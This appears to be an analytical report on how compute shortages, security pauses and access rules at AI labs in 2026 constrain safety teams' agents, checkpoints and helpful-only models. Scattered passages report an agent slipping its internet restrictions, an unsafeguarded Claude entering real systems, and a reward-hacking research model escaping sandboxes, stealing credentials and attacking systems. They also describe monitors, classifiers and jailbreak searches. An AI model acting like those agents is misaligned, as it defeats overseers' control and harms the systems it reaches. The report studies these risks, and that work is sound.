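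In early April, Anthropic stopped customers from using their subscriptions to run OpenClaw, another developer's agent tool. OpenAI also tightened its limits and ended a months-long offer of double usage on Codex, according to *AI companies are tightening token limits* (Fast Company Middle East). Claude had a series of outages. Anthropic said demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

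Anthropic relaxed its usage limits in early May, about six weeks after the peak-hour limits began. It announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. The same day, it removed the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers, doubled the five-hour limits on most paid plans and raised API limits for its Opus models.

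The shortage continued elsewhere. In March, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted, and the restrictions were still in place in late June, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Nusca (2026) in *Google*. The report relied on three unnamed people, and both companies declined to comment (The Star, *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports*, 2026). Anthropic was still spending heavily on short-term compute in the third quarter.

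### What an accelerator-hour displaces

A company can use the same accelerator to serve customers, train models or run its staff's agents. Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, told Fast Company Middle East that the choice is "super consequential" for frontier developers. A company may fall behind its competitors if it cuts back on training, but serving customers less frustrates them. When every accelerator is busy, the company can give one to a safety team only by taking it away from other work.

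If a safety team uses an accelerator-hour that would otherwise have served customers, the company loses the revenue from it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, so an accelerator-hour that costs $3 would have brought in about $20. The loss would be less than $6 according to internal data obtained by the Wall Street Journal, in which serving costs were more than half of revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The two estimates may cover different periods or treat free users differently.

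Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company could have met demand, as Nusca reports.

Displaced research is harder to price. In an invented example, a company training a model on 50,000 accelerators for 100 days gives 500 of them to a safety team, which lengthens the training run to 101 days. If each day of delay costs $10 million in revenue, the safety team's 1.2 million accelerator-hours cost about $8 each. But a one-day delay might have no noticeable effect, or it might let a competitor launch first.

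A small team's agents use very little of this capacity. OpenAI's researchers averaged 24.8 agent-hours each a day in mid-August, and a team of ten would use 248 a day at that rate. If an agent-hour costs $38 at API prices and serving it costs 15% of that, the team needs about 20 accelerators running around the clock, less than 0.01% of the number in Colossus 1. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need about 57,000 accelerators at the same cost per agent-hour, or about 5,000 if the API price were $3.40 per agent-hour, as in the first section's base case.

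A company short of capacity would gain almost nothing by limiting one safety team's inference, but could free thousands of accelerators by limiting all its staff. A small team is therefore more likely to be affected by a company-wide rule than by a decision about its own agents.

In Tae Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, published in April, Brockman said that compute had been scarce inside the company for many years, and that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much they get. He said the "most intense internal conversations" at OpenAI are about how to allocate it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, he has also said that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to invest in research. This suggests that OpenAI sometimes gives compute to customers at the expense of researchers.

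Staff may be able to use a model that the company lacks the capacity to offer widely, because serving a few thousand employees takes far less hardware than serving hundreds of millions of customers. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had better models than GPT-5 but couldn't offer them because it lacked the capacity, according to Fortune (2025).

### What is public about limits on staff

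OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published any token budget, approval threshold or priority queue for their own researchers' agents, and no current or former employee seems to have described one publicly. The closest thing is the system of quarterly budgets and "flex" requests described in Kahn's Fortune article, under which OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests. That system allocated GPUs in 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use.

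OpenAI's spending data suggest that any personal limits on inference at the company are loose. In October 2026, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of inference a day at API prices, so any daily cap must be at least that high for a tenth of its researchers. Median use also quadrupled in about two months, which would be hard under a tight, fixed budget. The data cover researchers in general, so a safety team could still have a lower limit.

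More is known about Meta, mostly through leaks. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked staff by how many tokens they used. More than 85,000 employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left agents running for hours to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the news broke. Fortune (2026) reports that the employee took it down without being asked to by Meta, and that Meta has a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

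The dollar cost of the total is uncertain. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts it at $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, or $15 per million tokens, but says Meta probably paid much less. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) gives about a quarter of that. If the tokens had the same mix as the base case in the first section, where 93% are cached input, they would cost only about $38 million at Opus 5.5 prices. With that mix, the average Meta employee would have used about six agent-hours per workday, including some that were wasted. That is a quarter of the later average in OpenAI's research organisation.

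Meta soon changed its attitude to heavy use. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had spoken approvingly of an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens, according to Fortune's May report on Amazon and Meta. In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees in a memo that internal AI use was on track to cost billions of dollars that year. Individuals and teams could not see or control their usage, so Meta was building a dashboard called AI Gateway and planned to introduce budgets and allocations in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) adds that the controls include limits on token spending and automated alerts for sudden increases.

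Exame's *Meta desistiu de medir funcionários pela quantidade de IA* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that by September Meta had also dropped AI use from its guidance for performance reviews, which removed one reason to waste tokens. Google's restrictions gave Meta another reason to save them. Meta's staff are the only ones known to have been told to economise partly because capacity was short, though the shortage was at Google. The public reports don't cover how any of this affected Meta's safety researchers.

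Other companies have set firmer limits. ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* lists several, and IBTimes UK reports others from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Company | Reported limit per employee | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day, down from $300 | Unnamed sources; a cut to $100 is planned |
| Apple, staff outside engineering | $100 a day | Unnamed sources; Apple is considering $25 |
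| Uber | $1,500 a month | In force since June |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | SemiAnalysis research |
| Some other businesses | $250 or $500 a month | SemiAnalysis research |
| Microsoft | No formal cap | Guidance against wasteful use |

The median OpenAI researcher would have used up Uber's monthly allowance in two and a half days in August and in less than a day in October. Apple employees can ask their managers for more inference than their limits allow, which is the clearest public example of an approval threshold. Many of them reportedly don't reach those limits.

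These companies pay suppliers for the tokens that count towards the limits. A frontier developer running its own model pays only the serving cost, so it has less reason to set limits this low unless capacity is short.

### How each kind of limit affects agents

A limit on tokens per minute controls how many agents can work at once:

agents at once = tokens allowed per minute / tokens each agent uses per minute

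The base-case agent writes 1,000 output tokens a minute, so a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute allows 100 agents if the company counts only output. Each agent also reads about 5,000 tokens of fresh input and 83,000 of cached input a minute, so the limit allows fewer agents if the company counts those too.

| Tokens that count towards the limit of 100,000 a minute | Used by each agent per minute | Agents at once |
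|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 100 |
| Output and fresh input | 6,000 | 16 |
| All tokens, including cached input | about 89,000 | 1 |

Even if only output counts toward the limit, 100 agents would often exceed it, because agents write in bursts. Suppose each agent's output per minute varies independently with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. To keep its average total output two standard deviations below the limit, the team can run *n* agents where *n* + 2√*n* = 100, which gives about 82. If it runs more, the server will reject or delay some requests, and the agents must wait and try again.

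Under a cap on simultaneous sessions, an idle agent uses as much of the team's allowance as a busy one. If a team can have 40 sessions open and each agent spends 45 minutes of every hour waiting for a training job, on average only ten are working at a time. The team can free up sessions by saving an agent's notes to a file, closing its session when the training job starts, and opening a new one when the job ends. If subagents count toward the cap, an agent with four of them uses five of the 40 sessions.

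Spending caps let the team decide how many agents to run, but the money can run out partway through an experiment. Anthropic's August experiments used five agents at about $4 an hour each, or $20 an hour in total. Under a cap of $300 a day, the agents would have to stop after 15 hours each day, and a 48-hour run would take 75 hours.

It also matters whether the cap applies to the team or to each person. At OpenAI in August, a cap of $600 per person would have stopped a researcher at the 90th percentile within about the first hour of a typical day's spending, while some colleagues left part of their allowance unused. A shared cap of $6,000 for a team of ten would let one person use what the others didn't need.

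A company can also let staff use spare accelerators on condition that it can take them back when customers need them. An agent usually survives this fairly well. Its transcript still exists, so it can continue later, although the company may have to cache the transcript again. A training job can lose hours of work if it hasn't saved a *checkpoint*, or copy of the partly trained model. If interruptions come at random, on average every *M* hours, and a job that needs *T* hours has to start again each time, it takes on average

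expected time = *M* × (*e*<sup>*T*/*M*</sup> − 1)

With an interruption every two hours on average, a 30-minute job takes about 34 minutes. An eight-hour job takes about 107 hours if it has to start over after each interruption, or about nine if it saves a checkpoint every half hour. The small models in the August experiments would suit this kind of capacity well, but a team training a large model would need frequent checkpoints.

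Companies can also reduce use by changing defaults instead of setting limits. SemiAnalysis found that some businesses had made cheaper models the default and left staff to select the expensive ones. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Many customers suspected it was saving compute, but Anthropic said it wanted faster responses, and later called the change the wrong trade-off. According to Nolan, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD reported that Claude was reading fewer files before editing code and needed more human help, though Anthropic disputed part of her analysis. If a safety team's agents make more mistakes at lower effort, researchers lose time even though the team uses fewer tokens.

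### Whether a team can work off-peak

Anthropic's peak window covered six hours a day, five days a week, or 30 of the week's 168 hours (about 18%). If a company halved its staff's allowance during such a window, a team that ran agents around the clock would lose only about 9% of its agent-hours.

A team that uses agents only during working hours could lose more, depending on where it is. For someone who works from nine to five in San Francisco, 10 of the week's 40 working hours fall inside the peak window. For someone with the same hours in London, where the window ran from 1 p.m. to 7 p.m. in summer time, 20 do. If the allowance were halved at peak, the San Francisco researcher would lose an eighth of their agent-hours and the London researcher a quarter.

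Long experiments can avoid the peak if they can run unattended. The 66 hours from 11 a.m. on Friday to 5 a.m. on Monday, Pacific time, have no peak, which is enough time for one of the 48-hour runs from August. April's five-day run wouldn't fit, but if it started at 11 a.m. on Friday and paused during each peak, it would finish at 5 a.m. on Thursday, only 18 hours later than without the pauses.

Other safety work varies in how long it can wait.

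| Work | Can it wait for a quiet period? |
|---|---|
| Grading stored transcripts | Yes |
| Searching for training methods with an automatic score | Yes, overnight or at weekends |
| Generating test prompts and data | Usually |
| Coding with a researcher who answers the agent's questions | Only if the researcher also changes their hours |
| Testing a new model just before release | Only if the launch date allows |
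| Investigating an incident in progress | No |
| Monitoring the company's own agents as they act | No |

The 82% is a share of hours, not of spare capacity. Anthropic doubled its customers' off-peak allowance in March, which suggests it had spare capacity at those times, but a company doesn't have to leave that capacity for its safety team. It can sell the quiet hours to batch customers at half price or give them to other research teams. The quiet hours may also get busier as more customers and staff leave agents running overnight.

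## How security restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic changed access in 2026

A security restriction can take away a team's access to a model completely, while a capacity shortage usually leaves the team with fewer agents. OpenAI restricted its own researchers' use of its most capable models three times between July and September 2026. The September restriction covered agents running on those models and lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI announced no exemption for safety work. Anthropic's pauses in August were narrower, and a rule it announced in November exempts safety research.

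### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which provided isolated environments where a model could run code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This would have stopped many automated experiments, since an agent that can't run code can't train or test a model. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume.

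OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In RL, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. From then on, researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments, and OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August because they didn't yet meet the new standard. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, but didn't say how many it had moved or how long they had waited.

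OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Most researchers seem to have kept their coding agents throughout. Median spending on agents at OpenAI roughly quadrupled between early July and mid-August, which would be unlikely if the restrictions had stopped ordinary use. The July restriction applied to research clusters, and staff may run their coding agents elsewhere. If so, a safety researcher could still ask an agent to write code or analyse results while an automated experiment waited for approval.

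### Where the compute went

OpenAI found that its GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the August rule, while its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

These percentages also reveal how much of the compute Astra had been using. If *A* is Astra's allocation before the rule and *N* is the allocation to all other models, then

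0.172 × *N* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *N* is about 2.9 times *A*, and Astra had about a quarter of the total. The table shows the change for every 100 GPUs in use before the rule.

| Models | Before the rule | In the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2%, which suggests that researchers can quickly find other uses for compute when they lose access to one model. However, OpenAI's figures cover the RL workloads it analysed, not the inference that staff use for coding agents.

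In July, by contrast, RL compute fell sharply after OpenAI shut down the container service, and it stayed low while teams adapted their work to the new environment. Researchers can respond to a rule about one model by using another, but switching models doesn't help if the company closes a service that every model depends on.

OpenAI doesn't report which teams used the GPUs that became available in August. A safety team might have gotten some of them if it had experiments on older models ready to run, but probably not if it spent the week moving its Astra experiments to a secure environment.

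### How a safety team could lose or gain

The July shutdown shows that a safety team can lose its best model overnight. The damage depends on what the team uses the model for. If the team uses agents running on Astra to write code, it can switch to another model, though that model may not do the job as well. If the team is testing whether Astra deceives people, it needs access to Astra.

Switching models wouldn't have helped much with cybersecurity research either, because OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to all cyber-related workloads, including those that didn't use Astra.

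But the restrictions also shifted scarce compute towards safety. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs allocated to Astra RL experiments went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. A company that can't fully use its best model until the model is safer has a strong reason to give compute to the people who can make it safer. Rohin Shah's argument for a low safety allocation depends on safety work being less useful to the company than other research, which is much less likely during a pause like this.

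The extra compute may have been modest, because Astra experiments were using fewer GPUs than before. If their allocation had fallen by 70% and 60% of the rest had gone to safety and security tests, those tests would have used 18% of Astra's earlier allocation.

It is also unclear who ran the tests. Engineers responsible for training systems could have done most of the testing, while a team studying long-term deception in older models got nothing extra. A safety team is most likely to benefit from a restriction if its work helps the company lift that restriction.

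### The September pause

OpenAI stopped a training run on 20 September after an agent got past its internet restrictions. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

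Since agents use tools, the pause would have covered a safety team's agents on those models too. OpenAI's statement included no exception for safety or alignment work.

Some safety testing with agents went ahead anyway. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and that they found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) adds that researchers gave the agents code and hints. Neither article names the model behind these agents. OpenAI may have made an exception for a paused model because it needed the testing to end the pause, or it may have used an older model, in which case the tests show how much safety work a team can do without the best one.

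ANI quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI seems to be counting from 20 September, when it stopped the first run, so the wider pause may have been shorter. It lasted at most eight workdays, or about 3% of a 250-workday year.

OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked, using a stored copy of the web instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A safety experiment that needs live websites would probably have to use a stored copy too or get special permission.

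The September pause doesn't appear to have reduced agent use for the month. The median researcher at OpenAI spent two and a half times as much per day in September as in mid-August. Researchers may have switched to models that the pause didn't cover, or used agents more before and after it.

OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A safety team planning a year of work around one model should therefore allow for more interruptions.

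### Anthropic's pauses in August

Anthropic mostly restricted testing and training. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped training those models for several weeks in its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings where they practise tasks.

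By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most RL. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated *classifier*, a program that detects particular kinds of behaviour. Anthropic did not mention a general pause on its staff's agents, about 30,000 of which were running at any given time that month.

A safety team that tests cyber capabilities would still have lost time. Anthropic's new safeguards could also interfere with the team's research. A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects a model aggressively probing or trying to escape from a test environment. This is sensible, but a team studying escape attempts may need to see what the model would do next.

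A team can get around this by simulating the tools. In a study of a deliberately misaligned model, Anthropic used another model to make up the result of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. A team that does this has to pay for the second model's inference as well as the first's.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the August pauses alongside the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but the transfer began in early April. Anthropic also moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

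The 150 engineers were about 5% of the roughly 3,100 employees Anthropic probably had in March, and they outnumbered the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted there. If the engineers and safety staff had all drawn on a fixed inference budget for safety, each person's share would have fallen by more than half. Anthropic hasn't said whose budget the engineers used. It said the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary, so safety researchers may also have had to put their own projects aside.

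In the autumn, Anthropic moved dozens more technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. That could free accelerators for safety research, but customers and other research teams will want them too.

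### A waiting period that exempts safety work

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule that could give safety teams an advantage. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic must first confirm that the model is safe to use internally.

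Safety researchers could therefore use the newest model for two weeks without competing with capabilities researchers for it. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the total would be eight weeks. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would cover most of the year if the same four models qualified.

However, the exemption lets safety researchers use the model but doesn't give them a share of compute to run it on. The advantage also depends on what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides this itself and that nobody outside the company can check its decisions. Some research could be classed as safety work or not. For example, fixing a training task that rewards cheating makes a model safer but may also make it more capable. If many researchers can describe their work as safety, the safety team will compete with more people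 for the new model.

Other security measures could delay access for everyone. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to run in highly restricted clusters, and Mathur reports that the company plans to move more research into similar environments. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. A safety team that can't get its experiments approved for a restricted cluster wouldn't benefit from the exemption.

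### What eight weeks without the best model costs

OpenAI's dates suggest that the longest interruption to an experiment would have been about eight weeks. An experiment that stopped on 20 July and was still on hold on 1 September would have lost 43 days by then. If it restarted later that month and then stopped again for the 11-day pause, it would have lost at least 54 days in total. There is no evidence that a safety team waited this long, and OpenAI gave safety workloads priority in August.

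A team that can't use the best model for eight of a year's 52 weeks loses about 15% of its agent-hours on that model. The effect on its total depends on whether it can switch:

share of all agent-hours lost = (8 / 52) × *b* × (1 − *q*)

*b* is the share of the team's agent-hours that normally use the restricted model, and *q* is the share of those hours that the team can move to other models. The table applies the formula to a team of ten people who each use 24.8 agent-hours per workday, or 62,000 agent-hours for the team over a year of 250 workdays.

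| Team's situation | *b* | *q* | Agent-hours lost | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the restricted model and can't switch | 100% | 0% | 9,500 | 15% |
| Uses only that model but can move half its work | 100% | 50% | 4,800 | 8% |
| Uses only that model but can move 85% of its work | 100% | 85% | 1,400 | 2% |
| Uses that model half the time and can move 85% of that work | 50% | 85% | 700 | 1% |

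The 85% comes from OpenAI's GPU data, so it is only a rough guide to agents. Switching agents could be easier, because a researcher can often change the model behind a coding agent without rebuilding an experiment.

An hour on the replacement model may produce less than an hour on the best model. If it produces 70% as much, the team that moves 85% of its work to the replacement loses 6% of its annual output instead of 2%.

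Switching to a cheaper model could increase a team's agent-hours. An agent-hour in the base case costs $7.25 on Claude Fable 5.1 and $3.40 on Claude Opus 5.5, so a team that switched from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 for eight weeks could buy 17% more agent-hours over the year with the same budget. The extra hours would help only if the team's researchers had time to direct the extra agents and the weaker model could do the work.

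Permanent safeguards can reduce a safety team's use of agents as much as a temporary ban. If a team had to cover the 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring from a fixed budget, it would lose about 17% of its agent-hours over a year, slightly more than it would lose from eight weeks without agents. The overhead varies widely between workloads, and OpenAI hasn't said whether monitoring comes out of each team's budget.

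The timing of a pause also matters. Eleven days are only 3% of a year, but about a quarter of the six weeks a team might have to test a new model before release. If the pause also delays the release, the team may get those days back.

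## Access to helpful-only and fine-tunable models

Even when no model is paused, a safety team can't do some of its work on the version of a model that customers use. It needs a *helpful-only* version, which the company has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, to test what a model could do if misused. It needs *checkpoints*, which are versions saved earlier in training, to find out when a trait arose. It also needs permission to *fine-tune* the weights, or train them further, to build a model with a known flaw.

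For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic let a research project train an early checkpoint of a frontier model. It doesn't appear to have said which of its staff can get the same access. The accelerators for this work can also cost far more than the AI agents that do it.

### What the released model can't show

If a model refuses dangerous requests, a test of its dangerous capabilities may only measure how often it refuses. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, cites results from an OpenAI test of advanced cyberattack requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security organisations, completed 95%.

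Switching off the safeguards around Sol changed almost nothing, so most of its refusals must come from the model's own training. A team exempt from the classifiers but without a helpful-only version would have estimated the capability at about 2%. However, the specialised version may have scored higher partly because of better cyber skills.

Anthropic had the same problem when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the finished model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short.

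A model can also give a poor answer without openly refusing, which makes it look less capable than it is. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low helpfulness. The transcripts came from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained checkpoints, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

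Checkpoints let a company trace a trait to a point in training and reverse it. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

The most demanding experiments combine checkpoints with fine-tuning. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own RL environments known to allow cheating, to see what happens when a model learns to cheat in training. In simulated cyber tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. Anthropic ran the same simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several public models, and none misbehaved as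 badly. A team repeating the experiment would need the earlier checkpoint, the flawed environments and enough compute for large-scale RL on a frontier-size model.

Some safety work needs a model with its safeguards on. A helpful-only model is useless as the target of a jailbreak search, for example, because it has no refusals to get around. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. That equals about 970 of Nvidia's older A100 chips running for 30 days.

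### The run on an early Opus 4.8 checkpoint

Most of Anthropic's August study of automated alignment researchers used small open-weight models, but one experiment used a frontier model. To test whether a current model could align a more capable successor, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index (158 against 156). The checkpoint had gone through an initial round of supervised training with some alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

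Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten alignment failures at once. For each attempt, it assembled a set of training examples. The trained model was then audited with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents difficult scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the behaviour. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, or that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more likely to notice that it was in a test.

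Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If that comparison counts examples, the production procedure would use about 36 million.

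The comparison with the released model favours Sonnet 5, which could keep adjusting its solutions to the audit that scored them. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 noisy scores. Anthropic's production training must address many problems besides these ten, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive RL on other tasks. Still, the run suggests that a safety team's agents could make real progress on a frontier model over a weekend.

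The project needed a checkpoint that Anthropic doesn't release, a way to train it more than 50 times, and accelerators to serve each trained version during its audit. In similar runs on open-weight models, each audit had 548 conversations, so 50 audits of that size would take about 27,000 conversations.

Chen and colleagues may not have had direct access to the model weights. They let Sonnet 5 supply only training data, to keep each attempt cheap and fast, so Anthropic could have run the experiment through an internal service that takes a dataset and returns a trained model.

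A service like that would rule out some of the better methods. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, agents that could choose only the data for ordinary supervised training closed at most 6% of the gap on sycophancy, while agents that could also change the training method closed 26%. About three quarters of the methods in the unrestricted run used *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity and so requires direct access to the model. The test covered one failure on one small model, so choosing only the data may work better elsewhere, as it seems to have on Opus 4.8.

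The run also doesn't show that a safety team can get a model before its release. Anthropic published its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) on 28 May, so by August the checkpoint was from an earlier version of a public model. A team that wants to fix a problem before launch needs the checkpoint during training.

However, the project included people who weren't permanent staff. Chen and colleagues did the work during the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Wen is affiliated with UC Berkeley. An Anthropic employee may still have run the part that used Opus 4.8.

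Chen and colleagues don't give the cost of this run or the number of agents. At the $4 an hour they report for agents on Opus 4.8, one agent would use $240 of inference in 60 hours. Twelve agents, the number in their runs on larger open-weight models, would use $2,880.

### Who gets access, and under what rules

Companies usually say what they use these versions for, but not which team uses them. The table lists some uses from 2026, including one from xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

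| Version | Use | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Several checkpoints and a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 | Automated tests of biological-weapons capabilities | Anthropic, team not named |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 5 | Influence-campaign test | Anthropic, team not named |
| Unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards | Cyber evaluations and defensive work | Anthropic, outside evaluators and some early-access partners |
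| Opus-class model trained on flawed environments | Research on cheating in training | Anthropic, team not named |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Authorised security research | Organisations approved by OpenAI |
| Early checkpoint of Grok 4.20 | Tests of refusals and catastrophic risks | Outside evaluators |

Some of these tests need very little compute. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, Claude predicted whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly. It had eight attempts in each of five set-ups, and each attempt could use up to 24 hours on one H100 and two million tokens. Testing one version of Claude takes at most 960 GPU-hours, or $2,880 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The tokens would add at most $1,600 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. For a test like this, getting permission to use the helpful-only version may be harder than paying for the run.

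Anthropic tightened its rules after Claude models running without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems during evaluations. By default, cyber evaluations should now run in an isolated computing environment, or *sandbox*, with no internet access. Testers have to check the sandbox before every evaluation and tell the model what is off limits. A monitor should watch the run and stop it if the model exceeds those limits. Anthropic asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them itself. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to its outside testers for higher-risk work.

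The weights are also getting harder to access. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain them. At the end of August, it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than its new rules require. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra include stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had already confined the model to higher-security environments under its August rule. A safety researcher who used to load a checkpoint directly may now have to request it and move the experiment to a restricted cluster.

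The companies have reasons to be careful. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. Exemptions can also reach far more people than intended. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers and the logging for about 50,000 contractors. They had around 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often weakly.

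A company's own staff may not be able to use all of its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a model that seems more powerful than Mythos and that it doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes this model as internal-only and mentions another that Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy widely even among its staff.

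Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published which staff can use a helpful-only model, who approves access or how long approval takes. It also isn't public whether safety researchers can fine-tune a frontier model without an executive's consent, or how many accelerators they would get for it. A safety lead would need this information to plan a year of experiments.

### What it costs to serve a custom model

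The released model is cheap to use partly because many people share it. Accelerators have to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, and one read can serve many requests at once, which is called *batching*. A fully fine-tuned copy has different weights, so its requests can't be batched with customer traffic. It needs its own accelerators, which cost the same even when no agents are using them.

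A team can avoid much of this cost by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights alone. A common kind adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, to each large weight matrix *W* that the team wants to change:

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

Here *x* is the input to that part of the model. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, together they contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Requests with different adapters can share the much larger multiplication by *W*, so a company could batch them with ordinary traffic if its serving software supports this and its security rules allow experiments to be mixed with customer requests. Adapters may not suit every experiment, such as a study of what full-scale RL does to a model.

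Suppose a team serves its own copy of a model with 72 billion parameters on eight GPUs. At $3 an hour each, they cost $24 an hour, or about $17,300 for 30 days. If *n* agents run on the copy all the time, then

cost per agent-hour = (number of GPUs × $3) / *n*

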